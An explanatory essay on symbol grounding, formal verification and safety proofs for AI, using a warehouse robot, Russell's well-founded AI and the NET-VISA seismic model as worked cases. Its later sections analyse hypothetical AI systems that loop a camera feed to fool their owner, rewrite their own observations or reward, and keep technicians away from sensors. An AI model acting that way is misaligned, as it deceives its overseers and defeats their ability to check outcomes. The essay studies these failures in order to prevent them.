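# Semantically well-founded AI: tying symbols to physical concepts, and why the choice of grounding matters for safety

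## Symbols, what they stand for, and what a safety proof says

In a semantically well-founded AI system, each part has a stated meaning, and the meaning of the whole follows from the parts and how the designers combined them. The idea matters most to researchers who want to prove mathematically that an AI system will not do certain kinds of damage. Their proofs consist of reasoning about symbols such as "person", "clear path" or "harm", and they protect people only if those symbols stand for the right things in the world.

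A robot that carries goods through a warehouse must not hit the people working there. Its software has a variable, "person_ahead", which is either true or false. This variable is a symbol, a name the system uses in its reasoning. Its referent, the thing or state of affairs it stands for, is a person in the robot's way. Grounding is the link between the two, including whatever machinery maintains it. Here the machinery is a laser scanner, a camera and a classifier, a program that sorts camera images into categories and sets the variable accordingly. If the classifier fails to detect someone crouching to pick up a dropped box, "person_ahead" is false while a person is ahead, and the software can reason logically from that value and still reach false conclusions about the warehouse.

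### Harnad's dictionary

*The Symbol Grounding Problem* (Harnad, 1990) gives the standard account of why symbols cannot supply this link themselves. Harnad defines a symbol system as a set of arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or events in a computer, that a machine combines by explicit rules. The rules operate only on the tokens' shapes, not their meanings. For example, if a programmer renamed "person_ahead" to "x17" throughout the robot's code, the robot would drive exactly as before. An outsider can interpret the system as being about something, but that interpretation is in the outsider's head.

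Harnad's example is someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. The learner looks up one string of characters and finds other strings, looks those up and finds more, and never learns what any of them means. Learning Chinese this way as a second language would be very hard but perhaps not impossible, since cryptologists do something similar with dead languages by drawing on their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible to learn Chinese this way as a first language, and a purely symbolic program is in a similar position. Some words must therefore get their meaning from something other than definitions. *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) examines how many words a learner must already know, probably through the senses, to learn all the others from definitions.

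One reply is that the symbols get their meaning once someone connects the system to the world in the right way, but Harnad argues that finding the right way is nearly the whole problem. His proposal has two layers. The bottom layer consists of non-symbolic representations, which are copies of what the senses deliver and detectors for the features that reliably separate, say, horses from everything a viewer might confuse with a horse. Names attach to the detectors, which he suggests neural networks could learn. In the top layer, the system combines grounded symbols into new ones, in the form "an X is a Y that is Z". For example, a "blocked aisle" could be an aisle that contains a person, and it would inherit its grounding from "aisle", "contains" and "person".

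A robot that applies logical rules to the output of a learned classifier has roughly this design. The design does not determine whether the classifier has learned to recognize people or high-visibility vests.

Harnad aimed his argument only at symbolic AI, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, whereas the philosopher John Searle had aimed his related Chinese Room argument at neural networks too. Harnad's problem still applies now that most AI uses neural networks, because a formal safety specification is a symbol system in his sense, whatever kind of controller it governs.

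Safety engineers, however, can settle for less than Harnad wanted. He was modelling minds, so he required meaning that is intrinsic to the system and not borrowed from its users. The warehouse robot doesn't need to understand anything. The meaning of "person_ahead" may exist only in its builders' minds, and that causes no harm as long as the variable is true whenever a person is ahead. Engineers still need a reliable link between the variable and what it stands for, but they can at least test for that.

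### Three inputs and a verdict

Formal verification is the branch of computer science concerned with proving that a system meets a mathematically stated requirement. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes it as a procedure with three inputs: a model of the system, S; a model of its environment, E; and the property to verify, Φ, called the specification. The output is yes or no, and a "no" usually comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails.

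*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) expresses the same task as E, M ⊨ P, where M is the system, P is the property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". E, M and P are all mathematical objects, so whether the relation holds doesn't depend on any actual warehouse. Wing notes that whoever does the proof has to assume that E and P are correct.

For some systems that assumption is fairly harmless. When engineers verify a device driver, the boundary between the driver and its surroundings is well defined, and they can make E include more behaviour than could ever occur, so the proof also covers the real case. Seshia and colleagues doubt that this works for a car in rush-hour traffic. It may be impossible even to list the variables that matter, and a model that permits nearly anything will produce so many spurious counterexamples that verification is useless. In the warehouse, if E allows a person to appear from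 nowhere half a metre in front of the robot, verification will find every moving robot unsafe. To get a useful proof of safety, the designers have to rule some things out, and each exclusion is a claim about what can't happen on the real floor.

Φ is also sometimes hard to write. For example, nobody has a good formal specification for a component that distinguishes humans from other objects. Seshia and colleagues recommend specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead, for instance that a moving vehicle keeps a minimum distance from any object. This specification doesn't mention machine learning, but if the vehicle relies on a learned component to detect objects, the property holds on the road only to the extent that the component detects them.

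Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, build a research programme on the same scheme. A guaranteed safe AI system, in their definition, is one that comes with a quantitative safety guarantee, which a verifier produces from a world model and a safety specification. They add three conditions:

- The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally after collective deliberation.
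- The guarantee is that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
- The world model covers every potential future effect that bears on the specification, and where feasible it errs on the side of including too much.

The table below shows how the terms correspond. The line between S and E is partly a matter of convenience. Here, the robot's control program is S, and everything physical, including the robot's own brakes, belongs to E.

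| Formal verification | Guaranteed safe AI | The warehouse robot |
|---|---|---|
| System S | AI system | The program that chooses acceleration and steering |
| Environment model E | World model | Equations of motion, limits on braking, what obstacles can do |
| Specification Φ | Safety specification | The distance to every obstacle stays above zero |
| Verification procedure | Verifier | A theorem prover |

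The newer scheme is less strict about the guarantee, which can be a plain "yes", an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate of that bound that improves with more computation. The world model can also be a distribution of models rather than a single one. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give.

They also explain why a world model is necessary. Without one, a verifier can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. It could prove that the robot issues a brake command whenever the scanner reads less than some distance, but not that nobody gets hit, because proving that requires a description of brakes, floors and people.

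### The robot's distance rule

A real proof about a robot of this kind makes the division of labour concrete. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, model a robot that drives forward along arcs. At least once every ε seconds its controller chooses among three actions. It may brake, which the rules always permit. If it is already standing still, it may stay put. Or it may accelerate along a new curve, but only if its gap to every obstacle satisfies

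gap > v²/(2b) + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where v is the current speed, b the braking power, A the maximum acceleration and ε the longest time that can pass before the controller decides again.

The rule follows from basic mechanics in the worst case, where the robot heads straight for the obstacle at full acceleration and cannot change its action throughout the interval ε.

1. While accelerating, it covers εv + Aε²/2 and reaches the speed v + Aε.
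2. Braking from that speed to a stop takes a further (v + Aε)²/(2b), which multiplies out to v²/(2b) + (A/b)(εv + Aε²/2).
3. The sum of the two distances is the right-hand side of the rule.

Suppose the warehouse robot is travelling at 2 m/s, with b = 2 m/s², A = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s. If it accelerates for 0.1 s, it covers 0.205 m and reaches 2.1 m/s, and it then needs about 1.10 m to stop. So it may accelerate only if the gap is more than 1.31 m. A robot that accelerates at 2 m/s² needs 1.42 m, which matches the value Mitsch and colleagues give for that configuration.

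The proof that this rule is enough uses induction over the controller's decisions. Its central claim is that the gap always exceeds v²/(2b), the distance the robot needs to stop from its current speed. If the robot brakes, the gap shrinks by no more than the stopping distance does, so the claim still holds. If it stands still, neither distance changes. The rule lets the robot accelerate only if enough room will be left when the interval ends. The computer-checked proof by Mitsch and colleagues, carried out in the theorem prover KeYmaera, also covers curved paths.

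Their theorem is that a robot which starts from rest and obeys these rules never touches a stationary obstacle in any run of the model, whichever permitted actions it chooses. Testing could not establish this, because tests cover only the situations someone tried. The theorem holds for every positive b and ε and every non-negative A, so it does not include a specific braking value such as 2 m/s². An engineer supplies that value afterwards, from a data sheet or a measurement, and in doing so ties the symbol b to a particular set of brakes.

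### What the proof takes for granted

*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* (2015) distinguishes verification ("Did I build the system right?") from validation, which it calls "validity" ("Did I build the right system?"). The theorem concerns only verification. Validation means checking that Φ fits what people want and that E fits the world, and Mitsch and colleagues state that formal verification cannot show whether a model is realistic. The survey also gives a reason why validation matters more for AI than for ordinary software. The correctness of a conventional program is relative to a fixed and known machine, while robots operate in surroundings that their designers know only in part.

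In the theorem above, "obstacle" means something that never moves. That includes shelves but not walking people, so the theorem doesn't prove that the warehouse robot's 1.31 m rule protects them, although that was the rule's purpose.

Mitsch and colleagues prove a second theorem for obstacles that move at up to some speed V. It increases the required gap by the distance such an obstacle can cover while the robot reacts and stops, which is V(ε + (v + Aε)/b). For someone walking at up to 1.5 m/s, this adds about 1.73 m, so the robot needs about 3.03 m. In one of their configurations, with 1.25 m of clearance, the top safe speed falls from 1.48 m/s among stationary obstacles to 0.77 m/s among obstacles that may move at 1 m/s. A model with V = 1.5 m/s does not cover a person running at 4 m/s, just as the first model did not cover the walker.

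The specification changes along with the model. A robot cannot prevent a person from walking into it, so the second theorem establishes only that the robot never touches anything while the robot is moving. This property, which Mitsch and colleagues call passive safety, still allows the robot to stop where a collision has become unavoidable. Validation has to determine whether this is what the warehouse's managers and workers mean by "safe", because a theorem prover cannot.

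"Gap" also has a technical meaning. The model treats the robot as a point, enlarges the obstacles to compensate, and takes the larger of the two coordinate differences as the distance. Those choices are sound or err towards caution. The actual robot's scanner, however, might sweep the floor at ankle height and miss a worker leaning out from a shelf. Mitsch and colleagues prove a further version for imprecise positions, in which the required gap grows by the largest possible error in the robot's estimate of where it is. This is an improvement, but someone still has to know the largest possible error, and the larger gap doesn't account for a person the scanner misses altogether.

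The remaining letters stand for plain physical quantities, but their values can also be wrong. ε must cover the combined delay from sensing, computation and motor response. If the image classifier sometimes takes long enough on a crowded scene to stretch the interval from 0.1 s to 0.3 s, the required gap to a stationary obstacle is 1.97 m, and the theorem does not cover a robot that keeps to 1.31 m. The value of b must be no greater than the deceleration the robot can achieve with its current load and tyres on the current floor. If a wet floor reduces that deceleration below b, the robot can hit someone even though its proof is correct.

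Dalrymple and colleagues defend proofs by arguing that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be false, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This defence is convincing for b, because a technician can check "The robot can always brake at 2 m/s² or more" with a tape measure and a stopwatch. It is weaker for "person", and weaker still for "harm", which they describe as vague at the edges. Writing such a word into a specification makes an assumption visible, but nobody can check the assumption until someone has decided what would make it true.

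## What makes an AI system semantically well-founded

If designers settled what makes each of a system's symbols true, the system would come close to what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls "well-founded AI". *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), given to a US Senate subcommittee, defines such systems by two features. First, they build on a "rigorous, decomposable semantic substrate", such as a logical or probabilistic language in which each piece of knowledge has its own meaning. Second, engineers can derive the properties of the whole agent from its well-defined components and the structure that joins them. *Safe AI*, a set of Russell's lecture slides, adds that all of this should rest on verified software. A proof about a program gives little assurance if the compiler or operating system might cause the machine to run something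 else.

In *AI*, a talk to safety researchers, Russell (2024) argues that engineers should be able to analyse an AI system the way they analyse a nuclear power plant or an aeroplane, which requires building it from elements they understand. Russell contrasts this approach with end-to-end deep learning, in which training adjusts billions of parameters until the system performs well and nobody specifies what the parts do.

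"Well-founded AI" is the name of Stuart Russell's research programme, not a standard technical term, and it is unrelated to the older meaning of "well-founded" in logic and set theory. AI2050, which awarded Russell a fellowship for this work in 2022, describes it on the page *Stuart Russell* as a combination of probabilistic programming, a theory of agents built from components, and formal verification. In an interview for AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Russell states the aim more broadly: people should be able to understand rigorously how a system works, what it knows, what it wants and what it will do.

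### Four conditions

Neither formulation comes with a test. Four conditions cover most of what Russell asks for, and an engineer can apply them to a particular system:

1. Every symbol has a stated referent.
2. The meaning of a whole expression or program follows from the meanings of its parts and how they combine.
3. Someone can check whether a symbol is true of a given situation.
4. Conclusions about the whole system follow from facts about its parts.

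The condition about checking goes beyond Russell's wording, but without it a stated referent is just a comment in the code.

The warehouse robot's controller is a good example of a semantically well-founded system. Its symbols v, b and ε stand for a speed, a deceleration and a length of time. A technician can measure each of them, the distance rule combines them by ordinary arithmetic, and the theorem uses them to show that no collisions occur.

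The classifier that sets "person_ahead" is less well-founded. Its variable has a referent, although the designers still have to decide how far ahead counts and whether to include someone on a ladder above the aisle. A supervisor watching the floor can check whether the variable is right. But nobody can predict which people the classifier will miss from what is known about its parts, so the derivation of safety cannot continue past the classifier.

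### What a probabilistic program means

Russell prefers to build AI on probabilistic programs, which are computer programs that make random choices with stated probabilities. His slides include a short program about fake accounts. The first line draws the number of people, typically around a thousand. The next lines make each person honest or dishonest, with about 95% honest on average, and give each honest person one login and each dishonest person about a hundred. The remaining lines set the chance that any two logins do business with and recommend each other, which is much higher when one dishonest person owns both.

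Anyone could run this program by rolling dice at each line. Each run produces a complete description of a possible world: how many people there are, who is honest, who owns which login, and who recommended whom. The probability of that world is the product of the probabilities of the rolls. The program therefore defines a probability distribution over possible worlds. Each line contributes to that distribution by a fixed rule, which satisfies the condition that the meaning of the whole follows from the parts.

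An investigator who has a list of logins and recommendations reasons by discarding every world that doesn't contain exactly those, then rescaling the probabilities of the remaining worlds to add up to one. The probability that two logins belong to the same person is the total probability of the remaining worlds in which they do. The investigator doesn't need to know in advance how many people exist, because different worlds contain different numbers of them.

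A similar program for the warehouse would treat "a person is in the aisle" and "the classifier reports a person" as two variables. Suppose the aisle contains a person 5% of the time, and the classifier reports one in 95% of those cases and in 2% of the others. When it reports a person, the probability that someone is there is

0.05 × 0.95 / (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 71%,

and when it reports nobody, the probability is about 0.3%. The robot described earlier just copied the classifier's output into "person_ahead". Here the symbol stands for something on the floor, the classifier's output is evidence about it, and the program puts a number on the gap between the two. The number itself may of course be wrong.

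### From detections back to earthquakes

Seismic monitoring is a full-scale example of this. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans all nuclear explosions, and about 120 seismic stations around the world monitor for violations. The stations send their signals to a data centre in Vienna, where software records an "arrival" whenever the vibration of the ground at a station jumps above its recent average. As many as 90% of these arrivals are noise. Other software has to work out which of the rest came from the same event, and where and when that event happened. *NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes a replacement for that second piece of software. The version in use at the time missed nearly a third of all events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and about half of the events it reported were spurious.

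NET-VISA is a probabilistic model of how earthquakes and explosions produce arrivals. Arora, in *Model-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring*, his doctoral thesis, classes it as an "open universe" model, meaning that the number of objects is itself unknown. Its main variables are these:

| Variable | What it stands for | What the model assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A disturbance of magnitude 2 or more, with a time, place, depth and magnitude | About 4.6 per hour worldwide, mostly near past events; ten times fewer for each step up in magnitude |
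| True arrival | A wave from an event that a station detected | The chance of detection depends on magnitude, depth and distance; the wave takes the standard travel time, plus a random error |
| False arrival | A detection caused by noise | Each station has its own constant rate |
| Coda arrival | A later peak in the tail of an earlier arrival | It follows soon after and comes from a similar direction |

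The model describes how events produce arrivals, so the monitoring centre needs Bayes' rule to infer which events occurred. Under this rule, the probability of a set of events, given the arrivals, is proportional to the prior probability of those events multiplied by the probability that they would produce those arrivals. NET-VISA searches for the most probable explanation in four steps.

1. It classifies every arrival as noise or coda.
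2. It takes each arrival and works backwards to a possible event. The direction of the wave gives a bearing, and its "slowness", which depends on the angle at which it came up through the ground, gives a distance.
3. It tries locations around that point, attaches other arrivals that fit, and scores the result. The score is the probability of the explanation that includes the event, divided by the probability of the one that leaves it out.
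4. It repeatedly adjusts the events and reassigns the arrivals, and it deletes any event whose score is below 1.

Stations that detect nothing also provide evidence, which the older methods ignored. If a station had a 90% chance of detecting a supposed event and detected nothing, the event's score falls to a tenth of what it would otherwise be.

Arora and colleagues fitted the model to two and a half months of data and tested it on a separate week, in which human analysts had identified 832 events. NET-VISA found 88.5% of them and the existing system found 69.7%, so missed events fell from about 252 to 96, with no increase in false events. The data centre in Vienna ran its own three-month comparison under different matching rules. NET-VISA missed 1,084 of 7,898 events and the older system missed 1,977, a reduction of 45%, or 55% excluding 340 events that neither system could have found from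 its inputs. Both reductions are smaller than the 60% in the paper's abstract but still large.

An even better reason to trust the symbol "event" is that about nine in ten of the events NET-VISA reported in the continental United States were also in the national earthquake bulletin, which draws on many more stations. Some of these would have counted as false alarms if judged against the list made by the treaty organisation's analysts. The bulletin listed 132 events over the test period, of which the analysts had found 3.0% and NET-VISA 14.4%. The variable refers to something outside the system that people with other equipment can look for.

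NET-VISA does less well on deriving conclusions about the whole from its parts. Its components determine exactly how probable any explanation is, but its search is greedy and may not find the most probable one. There is also no proven bound on how many events it will miss.

Several of the model's assumptions are also false. It treats events as independent, yet after the Tohoku earthquake of March 2011 the surrounding area alone produced aftershocks at five times the normal rate for the whole world. It also keeps detection rates constant, although a large earthquake can raise the background noise so much that most stations can hardly detect a magnitude 6 aftershock. NET-VISA still performed well on the Tohoku sequence: 862 of the 876 events it reported were in the reviewed bulletin, compared with 747 of 1,208 for the older system. Because each assumption belongs to a named component, Arora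 and colleagues could say which component to change and how, for instance by updating the local event rate after every interval.

### A large neural network

Suppose one large neural network replaced all the robot's software and turned camera images directly into steering commands. The images and commands would have clear referents, but nobody would have stated any for the numbers in between. The arithmetic that combines those numbers is exact and fully known, but it can't determine the network's meaning because the parts have no stated meanings to combine. For the same reason, engineers couldn't check those numbers against the warehouse floor unless researchers could find concepts in the network's activations after training. Engineers could still count collisions in trials to estimate the collision rate under similar conditions, but they would have no way to derive the rate for other conditions.

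A large language model fails in the same places, although its inputs and outputs are words. A reader can check the sentence "aisle 4 is clear", but the sentence does not give the value of any variable a designer has defined.

Many systems fall in between, and they show that a clear structure is not enough. Russell told the senators that an average human player, using an unusual but legal style, could defeat Go programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human. He presented this as a weakness of deep learning, but KataGo, the best-known of these programs, has a fairly transparent design. It searches a tree of possible moves and uses a neural network to suggest moves and evaluate positions. Each evaluation has a stated referent, the chance of winning from that position, and the search combines evaluations by known rules. KataGo lost because the network's estimate of that chance was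 far off in some positions.

### Wishful mnemonics

Labelling that number "chance of winning" didn't make it one. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about this habit, which he called "wishful mnemonics". (In programming, a mnemonic is a name that reminds the reader what something does.) Researchers were giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW (examples from Envisioning's *Wishful Mnemonics*) without evidence that the names fit. Readers then credited the programs with abilities that only the names suggested.

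The warning applies equally to "person". Suppose engineers estimated the 95% detection rate in the aisle program from recordings in which everyone wore a high-visibility vest. The variable called "person" would then track people in vests, and the 0.3% could be far too low for a visitor in a dark coat. Engineers could not find this error by checking the program's mathematics, because the program would still define a distribution over possible worlds and every calculation with it would still be correct.

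Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, reach a similar conclusion about formal semantics in general. They replace the question of whether a system's symbols are grounded with an audit. The auditor first declares the context, the type of meaning at issue, the disturbances the system must withstand and the population of situations that counts. The audit then asks, among other things:

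- whether individual words keep their intended meanings inside the system
- whether its interpretations of whole sentences match the intended ones, and whether training or evolution selected its internal states because they led to success
- whether small disturbances cause only small errors
- whether the system can handle new combinations of familiar parts

One example is a robot that is told "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl" in an unfamiliar kitchen, perhaps in poor light.

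Model-theoretic semantics, the standard mathematical method of giving a formal language meaning, assigns each symbol an object or a set of objects. Quigley and Maynard find that it composes meanings exactly. But an analyst stipulates the assignment from outside, and it isn't shaped by success in the world. The assignment specifies how a system should interpret the symbols but doesn't make the system interpret them that way.

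Like Harnad, they also require the agent itself to contain the mechanism that gives its symbols meaning. A warehouse doesn't need that, but it does need the declared disturbances. An accuracy of 95% applies only to the set of images tested, so before relying on it for the robot, an engineer would have to know whether that set included crouching people, dim aisles and dark coats.

The kind of assurance Russell wants requires formal semantics. Without it, nobody could derive a claim about collisions from claims about brakes and detection rates, or even state precisely what a detection rate measures. But formal semantics does not supply the grounding. In NET-VISA, the grounding came from a standard model of travel times, two and a half months of recorded arrivals, and the human analysts who had matched those arrivals to events. Someone would have to collect the equivalent for people in a warehouse.

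### Who writes the models

The usual objection to Russell's programme is that people can't build such models by hand for most of the world. Seismology is an unusually favourable case because it had tables of travel times and a law relating the number of earthquakes to their magnitude long before NET-VISA. No comparable table describes how warehouse staff move around a spilled pallet.

Russell (2022) writes in *If We Succeed* that the new monitoring system began as a probabilistic program that took only a few minutes to write, but that is true of the first version at most. The project began in 2009, and the 2013 model relies on features that a specialist designed to predict detections and on a search procedure written for this problem. The general-purpose inference methods in probabilistic programming languages make such work unnecessary in principle, but the custom search was faster and more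 accurate than the simple ones that Arora and colleagues tried.

Russell answers in the same essay that well-defined representations can be learned from data, as science was, instead of being made by hand. NET-VISA partly supports this. Estimating its parameters from 8,313 events took roughly an hour of computing, but people had chosen to include events, stations and waves in the model. Russell also predicted that within a decade AI would swing back from end-to-end deep learning towards modular systems of this kind, with neural networks connecting them to raw sensor data. Four years later, the most capable general-purpose systems are still large neural networks.

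But those same networks may remove much of the labour, because language models can now write probabilistic programs. *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models* (2025) tries this on open-ended everyday situations. A language model writes a probabilistic program for each situation, and the reasoning takes place in the program. The paper compares the results with evidence of how people reason and presents the approach as a proof of concept. Other groups have been working on similar approaches since 2024.

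This is encouraging about the labour of writing models, but the experiment measures agreement with human reasoning, which is a sensible goal in cognitive science and the wrong one for a safety proof. An environment model has to agree with the environment, and people can be wrong about, say, how far a loaded robot slides on wet concrete. The relevant test would resemble the one for NET-VISA. Researchers would have a language model write the aisle program, fit the program's numbers to some of the warehouse's records, and check how well it predicts the rest.

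Machine-written models also make McDermott's warning more pressing. A language model can produce a variable called "person_ahead", with a sensible comment beside it, in a second or two, so the name is even weaker evidence of what the variable represents than one an engineer chose. But people can read the resulting program. If one line limits walking speed to 1.5 m/s, a reviewer can point out that people sometimes run. If another gives the classifier a detection rate of 95%, the reviewer can ask where that number came from, and if the language model made it up, someone will have to measure it in the warehouse.

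## Choosing what a symbol stands for: sensor readings, physical states or human judgements

To measure how often "person_ahead" is right, someone first has to decide what would make it right. The variable could stand for a pattern in the robot's camera and scanner data, a person physically in its way, or what a supervisor watching the floor would say. On an ordinary shift, all three agree. They can differ once a system chooses actions to make a symbol true or false, because it may find an action that achieves this under one definition but not the others. For example, a robot rewarded whenever "person_ahead" is false could earn the reward by turning its camera towards the shelves while a person is still in its way.

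Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a cleaner case in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI system runs the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. The owner watches through a camera. The designers can ground the goal "the diamond is in the vault" in the camera image, the physical state of the vault, or a person's verdict.

### The vault in numbers

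Suppose a thief will take the diamond unless the system guards it. The system gains 10 points for success and loses 3 for guarding. It can instead loop the camera feed, which loses 1 point and keeps old footage on the screen. With these invented numbers, the best plan depends on the choice of grounding.

| Plan | What happens | Camera grounding | Physical grounding | Verdict of a judge who sees only the camera |
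|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard the vault | The diamond stays and the camera shows it | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 | 10 − 3 = 7 |
| Loop the feed | The thief takes the diamond and the camera still shows it | 10 − 1 = 9 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Do nothing | The thief takes the diamond and the camera shows an empty pedestal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system guards the diamond if the symbol stands for a physical state. If the symbol stands for sensor readings or human judgements, a system with the same abilities and beliefs about thieves loops the feed instead. It does this without any malfunction, because looping the feed is an easier way to satisfy the goal as written.

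The judge's column depends on what the judge knows. If the judge visits the vault with probability p and otherwise trusts the screen, looping is worth 10(1 − p) − 1 on average, so it beats guarding only while p is below 0.2. That threshold is the difference between the two costs divided by the value of success, so the judge has to visit more often as the cost of guarding rises relative to looping. If guarding cost 8 instead of 3, the judge would have to visit more than 70% of the time.

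A second sensor makes deception harder. Suppose the owner puts a scale under the pedestal, and faking its reading lowers the system's score by a further 1. Fooling both instruments then lowers the score by 2 and leaves 8, which is still better than the 7 from guarding. Guarding scores higher only when the whole deception lowers the score by more than 3, and it loses that advantage if the system discovers an easy enough trick. Christiano and colleagues favour having many independent sensors but don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently sophisticated plan might fool them all. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

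If a judge knew everything relevant, grounding a symbol in the judge's verdict would be equivalent to grounding it in the physical state. For some symbols, a verdict may be the natural choice. Whether an aisle is "tidy enough" depends on what people think of it, so measuring the aisle could not settle the question. The designers would still have to specify which people judge and how much they get to see.

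### The delusion box

Looping the feed is a mild case of a system controlling its own inputs. Ring and Orseau (2011) studied the extreme case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. Their "delusion box" is any mechanism that lets an agent rewrite what it observes. At every step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and a small program, d. The world produces an observation, o, and the agent receives d(o). Initially, d leaves o unchanged.

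Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. All four are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of a perfectly rational learner that no computer could run.

- The reinforcement-learning agent maximises a reward that arrives as part of its observations. It programs the box to deliver the highest reward at every step.
- The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal defined by its observations. It has the box produce those observations.
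- The prediction-seeking agent tries to predict its next observation. It feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict.
- The knowledge-seeking agent tries to learn as much as possible about its environment. It won't use the box consistently, because inputs that it wrote itself carry no news about the world outside.

For an agent that maximizes reward, let P be its estimate of the probability that a box exists, and let r be the average reward it expects without using one, where the maximum is 1. If it uses the box, it can expect at least P. If it doesn't, it can expect at most Pr + (1 − P), which assumes full reward in every world that has no box. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward once P exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that expects 0.5 without the box has to be 67% sure that the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 has to be 91% sure. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent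 has explored enough to reach the required certainty. They call their results "statements" supported by "arguments" because not all of them have full proofs.

The agents that use the box all have goals defined over observations, as the vault system does when its symbols are grounded in camera readings. The knowledge-seeking agent does not use the box, but it would not help the diamond's owner either, because its goal does not depend on whether the diamond stays in the vault.

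An agent that deludes itself may still be harmful. Ring and Orseau also considered environments that can alter the agent's code. They argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, the optimal reinforcement-learning agent in such an environment behaves exactly like an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact, because nothing else threatens its reward. By the same reasoning, a vault system that receives maximum reward from a looped feed would have an incentive to keep technicians away from the camera.

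### Goals defined on a model of the world

Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, tries to remove the temptation by defining the goal over the state of the world. He starts from his dogs. They are out of sight, he believes that they are resting in the kitchen, and he cares about how they are doing according to his mental model, whatever his eyes happen to show him. His agents compute utility in two steps. They infer a model of the environment from everything they have done and observed, and then they calculate utility from the hidden states of that model:

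u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) × u(h, z)

Here h is the history of actions and observations, q is the learned model, and the sum runs over every sequence z of hidden states that the model allows. For the vault this reduces to 10 times the probability that the diamond is there, minus the cost of the plan. The history includes the agent's own actions, so an agent that has looped the feed can stop treating the picture as evidence.

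Hibbard's main example is a world of three on/off variables. The agent observes two of them, can overwrite its observations, and scores a point whenever its action matches the third variable. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that in 1% of steps one of them takes the opposite value. An agent that overwrote its observations would miss these exceptions and guess less accurately afterwards, and Hibbard proves that the agent in his example will not overwrite them.

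The proof depends on the agent's need for information. Hibbard notes that in a perfectly predictable world, an agent that has learned the rules gains nothing more from observing. It would have no reason to fake its observations, but it would also have no reason to protect its camera. He presents the result as a demonstration by examples and doesn't prove it for any broad class of agents.

A harder problem is pointing at the right part of a model the agent has not yet learned. In the toy world, the designer writes "the environment variable that is not observed", and exactly one variable fits. Hibbard acknowledges that such a description may match nothing in the learned model, or several things. Even when it matches, the utility function refers to the variable in the agent's model, not the one in the world. In a later note, *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*,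 he concedes that the approach needs an accurate model. His example is someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and tries to dry their hair with it. He adds that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than by deluding themselves.

A utility function defined over states can also favour the wrong states. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes this point about wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of its own reward signal. A complete description of the world's state includes any distortion the agent has applied to its reward, so a designer can write a utility function over states that equals the distorted reward. The agent can then maximise utility by deluding itself. Likewise, "the screen shows a diamond" describes a physical state of the vault, but not the one the owner cares about. Hibbard objected that his own utility functions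 are different in spirit.

Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, ask how anyone could train a system to have the intended physical goal, which they call the problem of "generalizable environmental goals". Their example is a system that should put a sandwich in a room. Its training data come from a camera, a scale and a person who presses a button when food appears. Consider three situations:

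- In state A there is a sandwich in the room.
- In state B there is a printed picture of a sandwich in front of the camera, a rock of the right weight on the scale, and a person whom the system has tricked into pressing the button.
- In state C the system has unplugged its sensors and connected itself to a virtual world in which there is a sandwich.

Taylor and colleagues suggest starting from a state G that certainly contains a sandwich, because a person has just put one there. The system compresses each state s into a short list of features φ(s), and the utility of s is −‖φ(s) − φ(G)‖², which rises as s becomes more like G. If the features are chosen to best predict future observations, they will probably distinguish A from B, because moving the camera would reveal that the picture is paper. They may not distinguish A from C, because a good enough virtual world produces the same observations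 as A whatever the system does next.

To distinguish state C from A, they look at the state just before C, when the system could still have left the virtual world and found no sandwich. That earlier state's features should differ from A's. If features are allowed to change only slowly, C's features must stay close to the earlier state's, and therefore far from A's.

This is ingenious, but Taylor and colleagues say it still needs formalising and testing. A system might enter the virtual world in many small steps, none of which breaks the rule about slow change. Real events can also be sudden. A thief can take a diamond in a second or two, and features that change slowly might register the theft late.

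### What is true and what a person would believe

Christiano and colleagues would instead leave the camera where it is and ask the system what is happening. The SmartVault system contains a predictor, a network that forecasts what the camera will show after any given sequence of actions. A search procedure then picks the actions whose forecast looks best to people. If the predictor correctly forecasts the picture from a camera that a thief has tampered with, its internal calculations must somehow reflect the tampering. The problem of eliciting latent knowledge is how to train a "reporter" that reads those calculations and honestly answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

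To see how training might fail, they suppose that a person and the predictor both reason with a network of variables linked by probabilities, but with different variables. The person has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor has one variable for each point in space, recording what is there. Training could produce two kinds of reporter.

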